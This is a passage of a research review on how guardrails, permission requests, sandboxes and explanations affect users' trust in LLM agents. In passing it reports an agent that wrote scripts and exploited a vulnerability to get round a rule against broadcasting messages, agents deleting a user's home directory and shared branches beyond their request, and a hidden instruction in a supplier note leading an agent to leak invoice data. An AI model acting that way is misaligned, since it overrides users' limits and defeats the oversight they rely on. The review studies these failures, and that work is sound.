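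These comparisons are evidence against the idea that people trust a system more just because it follows rules. They are weaker evidence about guardrails, because the scripted chatbots used rules to produce their replies, while a guardrail can leave the conversation to the LLM and check only its actions. With a daily cap in place, the small firm's assistant could still interpret "Pay Maria for the August work and let her know". A guardrail that accepted only requests in a fixed form would make the assistant more like a scripted chatbot.

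### How run-time assurance works

Engineers who build aircraft and robots use a version of the deterministic guardrail called run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a primary controller, which may be a person or a complex program, that proposes actions to a simpler safety mechanism. The mechanism lets an action through if it is safe and otherwise changes or replaces it. Because the mechanism doesn't depend on how the controller works, engineers can verify it separately and don't have to re-verify it when the controller changes.

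In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a sharp turn in an F-16, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Software monitoring the jet's path detected an imminent crash, levelled the wings and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A safety mechanism must intervene earlier for a moving machine than for a payment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it can no longer avoid the crash. The safety mechanism must keep the car out of every situation from which it couldn't stop in time. With the daily cap, blocking a transfer is always enough to keep the total below 500.

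One common method uses a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the machine is from danger. Suppose an aircraft at position x must stay at least a distance D from a ship at position z. The function is

h(x) = ‖x − z‖² − D²

which is positive outside the forbidden circle, zero on its edge and negative inside. If û is the steering command that the pilot wants, the filter looks for the command u that

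minimises ‖u − û‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The first part keeps the new command as close as possible to the original. The second limits how quickly the aircraft may approach the ship, and the limit tightens as the aircraft gets closer. For example, with α(h) = 0.1h and time in seconds, h can shrink at a rate of at most 10% per second, so it never reaches zero.

The proof assumes that the equations accurately describe the real aircraft and that a permitted command always exists. If several ships close in from different sides, there may be no command that satisfies the condition for all of them.

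### An automated pilot with and without collision avoidance

The closest analogue to a guarded LLM agent is an automated pilot that Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues tested in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024). Participants sat in a simulated aircraft cabin and looked for armed ships among fishing and cargo vessels while the automated pilot flew. Flying too close to an armed ship damaged the aircraft. The basic version of the pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to steer it around the danger zones. The collision-avoidance version avoided them by itself, using a filter of the kind described above.

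A companion paper, *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, describes the experiment in more detail. Thirty people completed it, and the analysis covers the 27 with complete data, most of whom had never flown an aircraft. Each person flew eight scenarios in a balanced order, covering four versions of the pilot at two difficulty levels. The easy scenarios had 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and the hard ones had 20 ships moving at 15 knots.

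| Measure | Effect of collision avoidance |
|---|---|
| Damage | Little damage with either version in easy scenarios, less damage with collision avoidance in hard ones |
| Mission time | Longer |
| Spread of scores for damage and time combined, hard scenarios | Interquartile range fell from 0.163 to 0.057 |
| Correct answers about the situation, easy scenarios | No change |
| Correct answers about the situation, hard scenarios | Fell from 70.3% to 44.4% (p = 0.014) |
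| Trust | No separate score for each version |

Agbeyibor and colleagues don't report average differences in damage or mission time, so the size of those effects is unclear. Collision avoidance made results in the hard scenarios much more consistent, as measured by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the scores. The combined score, which runs from 0 to 1, weights damage and time equally, so a crew that cared more about speed could judge the trade-off differently.

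The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety filter, because the collision-avoidance version also used A*, a standard path-finding method, to plan routes around the ships. This is like adding a guardrail and a better planner to an LLM agent at the same time.

### Less awareness, and failures without warning

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. The researchers measured it with one question after each scenario. Going by the percentages, 19 of the 27 participants answered correctly in the hard scenarios with the basic pilot, and 12 did with collision avoidance. This looks like the complacency that trust researchers would predict, since participants no longer had to steer around the ships themselves.

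However, the researchers' questions varied. In the hard scenario, for example, they asked how many red ships had appeared when participants used the basic pilot, but which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships when they used collision avoidance. The second question may be harder. Eye-tracking showed that participants looked at the control screen just as much with collision avoidance, so if they were less aware, it wasn't because they looked away.

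The filter's failures better indicate how people relied on it. In some hard scenarios, it couldn't find a safe command because danger zones overlapped or ships closed in from several directions. The automated pilot gave no warning and kept flying towards the ships. Participants who didn't notice and take over suffered damage, and the researchers attribute five unusually high damage scores to such failures. Agbeyibor and colleagues regard this as over-reliance, but participants had little chance to rely on the filter appropriately because nothing on the screen showed that it had stopped working.

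The evidence on trust is much weaker. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire only once, after the last scenario, so their answers covered all versions of the pilot together. In interviews, they said collision avoidance gave them much more trust in the pilot, but according to the companion paper, the statistical results don't strongly support this. Participants who experienced a failure said their trust fell afterwards. Most said that in real life they would let the pilot handle general navigation but would hesitate to trust it close to enemy ships, where the filter matters most.

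Agbeyibor and colleagues conclude that people calibrated their trust when the system failed. The lower trust matched the filter's actual reliability better, but people reached it only after the aircraft had been damaged. With an LLM agent, users might similarly discover a gap in a guardrail only after the agent has lost money or leaked personal data.

The simulator study shows that a guarded system can prevent more harm while its user becomes less able to step in. How far this applies to LLM agents depends partly on what the user can see. Participants could see the aircraft turn away from a ship and its planned path in green on the screen, whereas a payment cap can work without the user noticing. The automated pilot also had one main danger to avoid, which the filter covered, while an assistant that handles email and payments has several.

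Guardrails around LLM agents have an advantage over aircraft software when they fail. Most payments can wait, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while its software looks for a safe command. If the small firm's guardrail loses access to the payment records, it can block all transfers and send the owner a message explaining the reason. The owner needs that message because someone who relies on the software to track daily totals may not know how much has already been paid.

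## Experiments on refusals, plan approval and confirmation requests

The owner of the small firm notices a guardrail, and can judge it, only when it refuses an action, asks for approval or explains a decision. Researchers have studied all three moments, but seldom with a guardrail made of ordinary code, so it matters whether code, a person or a model does the checking. Code can compare a transfer with the daily cap, but when the assistant asks, "Shall I send this?", the owner has to check it. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent that browses the web and edits files, a language model decides whether an action needs the user's approval.

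### Refusals and false blocks

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States each rate eight responses from a chatbot. The requests were neutral in themselves, such as how to check someone's academic achievements, but each came with a motive the participant was asked to adopt. In one version of that example, the participant was an employer verifying a job candidate. In the other, the participant was trying to get into a university's database without permission.

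The chatbot either answered fully or declined in one of four ways: it refused flatly, refused with a reason, refused and offered something related, or gave only general information without mentioning that it was holding anything back. For half of the participants, it answered the legitimate requests and declined the malicious ones. For the other half, it did the reverse, so it declined their legitimate requests as a false block would.

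The table shows how ratings on a 7-point scale differed from those for a legitimate request that the chatbot answered in full. The figures are sums of the relevant terms in the study's regression.

| Response | Satisfaction, legitimate request | Satisfaction, malicious request | Frustration, legitimate request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full answer | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| General information only | −1.6 | −1.6 | +1.3 |
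| Refusal with an alternative | −3.0 | −2.8 | +2.6 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.2 | −2.5 | +2.7 |
| Flat refusal | −3.9 | −3.3 | +3.3 |

The type of response mattered far more than the motive. The totals don't support Zheng and colleagues' claim that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than people with legitimate motives. That claim relies on separate coefficients for the motive, the response and whether the chatbot had responded appropriately. In this design, the motive and the response together completely determine whether the response was appropriate, so the regression can't separate the three effects and only the totals are meaningful.

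Zheng and colleagues also report that satisfaction depended most on whether the response matched what participants expected the chatbot to share. This finding is less informative because the same person rated both satisfaction and the match with expectations, moments apart.

The study suggests that a bare "Payment blocked" is the worst message for a false block. In the study, giving a reason made the refusal of a legitimate request about 0.8 points less unsatisfying. A reason could help more with a deterministic guardrail, because the message can include the exact rule and the figures the code used. Suppose the bank rejected this morning's transfer to Maria, but the guardrail still counts it towards the cap and blocks the second attempt. An owner who reads "300 already sent to Maria today" can see that the records are wrong.

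The best-rated way of declining was to give a general answer, deliberately vague so that it seemed cooperative. This doesn't work for payments, because an assistant that replied "Transfers can take a while to arrive" would leave the owner thinking Maria had been paid. The assistant could instead do the permitted part of the task and say plainly what it had not done, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test that.

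The satisfaction ratings for malicious requests are less relevant to agents, because participants wanted what the chatbot refused, even when they were only playing a role. A guardrail around an agent often blocks a mistake by the agent or something an attacker planted, and the owner may be glad of it. Participants were also nearly as satisfied with full help for a malicious request as for a legitimate one, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a block was right.

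The study had no trust scale. Its closest measure was willingness to use the chatbot again, which averaged 5.5 after a full answer and 2.5 after a flat refusal. Participants had nothing at stake and saw each kind of refusal once, so the ratings can't show how people react to a guardrail that blocks legitimate payments every week. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that people may see an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence.

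### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied plan approval with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan for a task, then turned each step into one action in a simulated environment. The 248 participants worked through six tasks, including a currency exchange, a credit card payment, an alarm and a trip to Japan, and earned a small bonus for each good plan and correct result.

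Participants could edit the plan before it ran, supervise its steps, do both, or do neither, depending on their group. Supervising meant approving each action, commenting on it or replacing it with their own. After each stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan or the process to give a correct outcome. He et al. counted trust as calibrated when a person trusted a flawless plan or correct result, or distrusted a flawed one.

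| | Neither | Supervise steps | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibrated trust in the result | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

None of these differences was significant. The results row leaves out tasks in which a participant's edits had made the plan worse. Involvement also had no significant effect on the trust participants reported in a final questionnaire.

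The 50% for plans is what a person would have scored by trusting every plan, because three of the six original plans were flawless and three were flawed. The figures for individual tasks imply that participants who couldn't edit trusted a plan about 87% of the time, whether it was flawless or not.

Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake, because the assistant sometimes succeeded anyway. In the credit card task, more than 70% of the unedited plans led to a correct result. The currency exchange task is the clearest case of people being misled by a plausible plan. The user wanted two trades, and the plan put both into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step. The task failed every time the plan was left unedited. Yet 80 to 89% of participants trusted the plan, and more than half still trusted the result even though one of the trades had not been made.

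Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing raised success in the currency exchange task from zero to between 10 and 13%, but lowered it in the alarm task from about 92% to 79%, because some people spoiled a perfect plan. Supervising the steps helped with the trip to Japan, where the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Success rose from about 5% to 22%, which means most supervisors still missed the error or failed to correct it.

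Editing and supervising also made the work more demanding and left people less confident, without making their trust any better calibrated. One participant mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine".

In this experiment, the user was the only safeguard. If the plan had listed its actions in a fixed format, code could have caught the missing trade by rejecting any step that contained two actions. Code couldn't as easily have judged whether an itinerary suited the traveller. If code did the first kind of check and people did the second, people would have fewer details to inspect, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would inspect those details more carefully.

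### Similar mistakes with newer agents

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, so these success rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a current agent, but smaller studies from 2026 find that people still accept plausible work that is wrong.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people used Magentic-UI, with 12 participants in each. In the first, participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. People who accepted a wrong answer in the later studies often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

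The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but the rise in misplaced confidence suggests that users' confidence can be a misleading measure of how well a display works.

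In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. A better agent with fewer visible failures could make this problem worse, because its remaining errors would be the ones people are poor at noticing.

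### Asking before each action

Asking users for confirmation more often has drawbacks. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) wanted some checkpoints before the end of a task, but one would rather do the work themselves than check every step. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe paying less attention to permission requests as the requests become familiar.

Users who set standing rules for an agent should get fewer confirmation requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested such rules with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

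One group of participants approved or denied every action. In another, a language model let eight harmless actions through and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Software then applied these rules the same way every time.

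People with their own rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, 40%, compared with 60% for those who had to approve every action and 54% for those with the model. Only the difference between the rules and approval groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants' choices, rather than a software fault, let overreaching actions through. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the software usually passed the decision back to them, and they approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they saw. The 16 "never" rules stopped all 31 overreaching actions they covered, but also blocked 11 actions that the task required. In the group with the model, the automated check also referred every overreaching action to a person, and people approved 46% of them.

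Some approvals may have been sensible. Everyone with an "ask" rule who saw the assistant's offer to call the airport and confirm a flight accepted it, and many owners would welcome such a call. But participants also approved 24 of the 56 overreaching actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, which is harder to defend.

The study doesn't show why people approved more under their own rules. They may have become complacent because they felt the rules already protected them. Another possible reason is that stricter people chose "never" and so dropped out of the approval figures, but this can't explain the lower overall share of blocked actions. Yan added participants to the group with rules after random assignment had ended. Among those assigned at random, the gap from approving everything was slightly larger, at 25 points, though only 16 of them had written rules.

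Participants in all three groups reported high control, with no reliable difference, so feeling in control was a poor indicator of how well the arrangement protected them. This qualifies the suggestion from the forecasting experiments that some choice makes people more willing to use a system. An owner who chooses a cap of 300 or 500 decides in advance how future payments will be handled, but one who chooses "ask" still has to decide on each payment as it comes up.

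Yan's experiment fixed the category of every action beforehand, but in a working prototype, a language model assigns tools to categories. In a simulation, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

### Showing the reasons

An explanation might help people judge an action or just make them comfortable with it. In *Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency on trust*, Luo, Du and Yang had 28 participants play a treasure-hunting game with an assistant that used logical rules instead of a language model. With the explanatory display, participants saw every possible move, its chances of success or harm and its expected score. Without it, they saw only the recommended move.

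With the display, trust rose to about 8 out of 9 over five rounds, while it stayed near 6.8 without it. People who saw the display also followed more recommendations, but their scores didn't improve significantly. Because the assistant played almost as well as possible, the higher trust was justified, but the experiment can't show whether the display would have helped anyone catch a bad recommendation.

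*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) did test that. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains raw invoice rows.

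Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 such requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
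| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last display quoted the user's restriction and gave details, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Each detail was linked to the recorded steps behind it. The person had to decide whether the restriction had been broken.

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The extra benefit of arranging them around the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The arrangement made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People also became slightly more reluctant to approve legitimate requests, so some of the fall in unsafe approvals may reflect general caution. Even so, the display improved overall accuracy.

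Hossain and colleagues also tested the software behind the display as a guardrail, with no person involved. It tracks which files contain data from which sources, much as CaMeL and FIDES do, and makes no calls to a language model. Among 120 violations and 120 harmless actions, it would have let through 7 violations (6%) and blocked 7 harmless actions (6%). People with the best display approved 24% of unsafe requests and denied 14% of legitimate ones. The two tests used different cases, so the comparison is rough, but it favours using code for every decision that code can make. The software's advantage depends on complete records, because it caught far fewer of the more complex violations when some records were missing.

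Neither study showed people whether an action had passed or failed a coded rule. No published experiment appears to have measured trust or error detection after users were told which rule had blocked an LLM agent's action, or that the action had passed its checks. Testing the message about passed checks is most urgent, because when a guardrail blocks every violation it detects, people review only actions that passed. An owner might take "Checks passed" as a guarantee, as some developers in Dhanorkar's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did with test results.

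By Hossain and colleagues' figures, about 1.4% of violations would take effect if the software let through 6% and people reviewing the remaining actions still approved 24% of the unsafe ones. If people stopped reading because they saw "Checks passed", the figure would return to 6%. The 1.4% estimate is probably too low, because violations spread over several steps were harder for both the software and the participants to catch. A narrower message, such as "Within the daily cap; recipient not checked", might reduce the risk that people stop reading. Hossain and colleagues propose testing whether people notice deliberately wrong summaries, and researchers could test the software's verdicts in the same way.

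## Interviews, surveys and records from agents in use

Experiments on confirmation requests usually last about an hour, but people who work with agents may answer such requests every day for months. Surveys and interviews record what these people say they want, and company records show what they approve. Much of this evidence comes from real work, but none of it compares people's trust in the same agent with and without a deterministic guardrail.

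### An email sent without a preview

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages from the user's own computer. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
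|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check a final assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted OpenClaw significantly less with the email than with any other task except the schedule, and they wanted to be asked first far more for the email than for any other task. OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them, and all 20 students named this when asked what was most confusing or risky about the task.

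Pochampally and colleagues conclude that trust fell because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, not because the stakes were high, since the assignment check had higher stakes but ordinary ratings. However, in that task the agent only recommended a file and took no irreversible action. The email was the only case in which the agent did something both irreversible and visible to others, so it is impossible to tell which property mattered. It also had the lowest rating for success, so some students may have trusted the agent less because the email wasn't very good. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, which may also have affected the ratings.

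The study calls the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the agent did more than they would have authorised. However, the task was to write the email and send it, and one student who had told OpenClaw to send it still wanted "a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" before a person had reviewed them. That student seems to have wanted to approve the finished text separately from the task. A deterministic guardrail can allow this by holding every email until the user presses a button. This works without interpreting the email, but it doesn't ensure that the user reads it.

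When asked which guardrails they wanted, 15 students chose better previews, 13 chose stronger confirmation requests and 13 chose better security guarantees. Previews and confirmation requests give users another chance to catch a mistake, but only a security guarantee could protect users who aren't paying attention. It is unclear from the answers what that guarantee should cover.

### What business users and developers ask for

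*Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) reports a survey and interviews by researchers at SAP, which sells business software. The participants use AI at work, mostly in software-related jobs such as developer, product manager or consultant. In the survey of 22 people, human control came first among eight qualities of an agent. In the 12 interviews, people explained that they wanted to approve important decisions and be able to stop the agent, but didn't want to supervise every step.

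The researchers then tested control in screen designs for an agent that plans how to load trucks. They showed 107 people pairs of screens and asked which they preferred. Detailed information on the agent's progress, reasoning and data raised a screen's chance of being chosen by 38 percentage points. A warning on doubtful recommendations raised it by 22 points. A button to stop or pause the agent raised it by only 5 points (95% interval 0 to 10), which wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

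A stop button is useful only when something goes wrong, and nothing went wrong on these screens, so people may have undervalued it. The detailed display also changed much more of the screen than a button did. Still, buyers could undervalue a payment cap too, and choose an assistant that explains its actions over one that can't overspend. The experiment measured preferences between pictures, so it can't show which agent people would trust.

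Developers who build agents seem to value enforcement more. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build agents for software engineering ("SE") and surveyed 80. Of those surveyed, 80.8% considered it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the model's instructions. The question covered intercepting tool calls, restricting access, isolating the agent and requiring a person's authorisation, so we can't tell what they thought of fixed rules alone. A slightly larger share, 83.8%, approved of turning recurring project knowledge into reusable instructions.

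The interviews suggest teams don't always follow this advice. Some were reluctant to add safeguards that might make an agent less capable. One interviewee said everyone knows the danger, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed".

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers who use coding agents what would make them grant more autonomy. Of 175 answers, 66% mentioned reliable work, 35% a clearer view of what the agent is doing, 34% limits on what it may do, and 19% ways to limit or undo damage. At least one of the last three was mentioned in 59% of answers.

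Ninety developers also named the one thing they would fix or add. Of these, 32% had mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12% did when asked for a single improvement. Mentions of reliability hardly changed, at 64% and 61%. Part of the drop in mentions of limits must come from having to choose one thing, but developers also seem to think of guardrails mainly when asked to hand over more work, and otherwise want an agent that does the job properly.

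### Why a wish for guardrails isn't evidence of trust

The students never used a version of OpenClaw that held back their emails, so their answers about guardrails are predictions and can't show whether one would have restored their trust. They agreed strongly (4.45 out of 5) that they would use such an agent in future with the right safeguards, but the statement left each student to imagine whatever safeguards would satisfy them.

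People may also want a guardrail because of a distrust that it wouldn't remove. The owner of the small firm might want a daily cap because the assistant seems careless, and still think the assistant is careless a month after getting the cap.

Wu and colleagues' survey offers a rough test of whether safeguards reassure developers, since reassured developers might be expected to give their agents more freedom. The researchers compared the autonomy that developers granted in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, with their use of 10 safeguards. None of the 110 associations was significant, so the survey doesn't support the claim that guardrails and greater delegation go together. Safeguards may still reassure developers, because cautious developers may both add safeguards and grant less autonomy, which could hide the effect.

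### How often people approve requests

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before running most commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

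A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. To measure how many dangerous requests people stop, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

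The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no files of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Their behaviour fits the experiments on plan approval, in which people often accepted faulty plans that looked reasonable.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of the 203 developers said they required approval or a warning before risky actions. Yet 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or other outside tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved actions without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. These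 figures are self-reported, and a quick approval can be sensible when the action is familiar and harmless.

Approval habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

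Anthropic interprets this as growing trust and a change in how users supervise. That is plausible, but people might also switch off approval requests because they are tired of them. Interruptions would rise in either case, since a user who no longer approves each step has to interrupt the agent to correct it. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), which is closer to guiding the agent than to preventing an accident.

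As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written permanent rules that let commands run without a permission request. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% who allow, for example, anything run through Python. The second kind of rule is hardly stricter, because a Python program can also delete a folder. Both kinds are deterministic but stop almost nothing. A quarter of interactive sessions also start with permission requests switched off.

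In August 2026, Anthropic began using "auto mode" by default in place of most permission requests. It is largely a neural guardrail, since fixed rules settle only the simplest cases and a trained model assesses the rest. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the testers' study. In the earlier article, an older version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Ordinary code couldn't have determined whether "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) permits the agent to overwrite a project's history either, because that depends on what the instruction means.

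### Fewer requests through sandboxing

A sandbox limits where an agent can act, so the user does not have to approve each action. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced one for Claude Code. The operating system lets the agent change files only in chosen folders, and a separate program lets it connect only to approved internet addresses. These limits also apply to any program the agent starts. Commands within the limits run without approval, and the user decides whether to allow anything that would exceed them.

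In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. This is the clearest published figure for how a deterministic guardrail changes the work of an agent's users, but it doesn't measure trust. Because the software asked less often, engineers could have relied on the agent more without changing their opinion of it.

The figure also doesn't show whether people read the remaining 16 requests more carefully. If the testers missed dangerous commands more often late in a session because they had seen many requests, a sandbox should help. Anthropic doesn't report repeating the test with a sandbox in place.

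Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that users have to configure each new capability, and that tasks needing access to the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. A user who tires of this can turn off permission requests instead, which takes no effort but offers no protection.

Another way to reduce requests would be to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic used a language model to classify about a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and the model labeled 0.8% of them irreversible. A guardrail that held only those calls would interrupt someone about once in 125 calls, which is close to what the students seemed to want. An agent that mostly emails customers would be interrupted far more often. The developer would also have to decide in advance which tools count as irreversible. The model behind the 0.8% estimate often had no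 information about what happened after a call.

### Three failures and the rules that might have stopped them

One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described a system in which an agent had started several thousand others. The agents lost their instructions when the text became too long for the models to take in, and they deleted a user's home directory, the folder that holds a person's own files. A rule enforced in code against deleting anything outside the project folder would have prevented this, since code doesn't lose a rule when a conversation gets long. But the rule would have to cover every program the agents could start, as a sandbox does, and not just a single "delete file" tool.

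Another interviewee's agent had a rule against broadcasting messages, but it spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and got around the rule. The check belonged at the point where every message leaves the system, whichever script sends it. Adding a second rule to the same tool wouldn't have helped.

The third case comes from Anthropic's log of its own agents' mistakes. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent searched the shared server for matching branches and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A rule could hold every deletion on the shared server until the user confirms it. It would also hold deletions the user wanted, because the request doesn't specify which branches to delete. Confirming would be a small burden if deletions are rare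 enough for the user to read each request.

The first two accounts are interviewees' recollections and the third is a company's summary of its own records. None includes a measurement of anyone's trust before or after the failure, so the failures' effect on trust is unknown. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice were less careful than those who didn't. Of those who knew, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

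Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Developers who delegate more may hear about more problems, in ways the survey's questions on use don't capture. Still, the result shows that people can know about incidents and approve carelessly, so a company can't rely on news of accidents in place of a guardrail.

### Who is missing from the evidence

Surveys of current users leave out people who tried an agent and gave up. If they left because of distrust, the remaining users will appear more trusting than the full group that started. This could produce the rise in automatic approval that Anthropic reported, even if nobody's habits changed. Suppose 100 people start using an agent equally often, and 20 of them approve everything automatically from the first day. If 50 of the other 80 give up, 20 of the remaining 50 approve everything automatically, so the share rises from 20%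 to 40%. Real users' habits no doubt do change, but Anthropic's published averages can't separate the two explanations.

Incident records contain only failures that someone noticed and decided to report. They omit undetected failures, such as an email that leaked a customer's details without anyone finding out, and ordinary deletions that a new rule would have blocked. This makes it easy to find a rule that would have stopped a known accident, but hard to know how many false blocks it would have caused.

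Comparisons between users who chose different safeguards are also unreliable. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety software had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and if they preferred to approve actions by hand when working on important systems, manual approval would look worse even if it protected them equally well. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product and wanted to change the default.

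Companies could get better evidence from the way they release new features. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for individual and team subscriptions, while large companies still had to turn it on. While the defaults differ, Anthropic could compare how interruptions and harmful actions change in the two groups. A company introducing a sandbox could get even better evidence by randomly choosing which customers get it first, then asking them and the customers still waiting the same few questions about trust. Both groups would be answering about an agent that puts their own files at risk.
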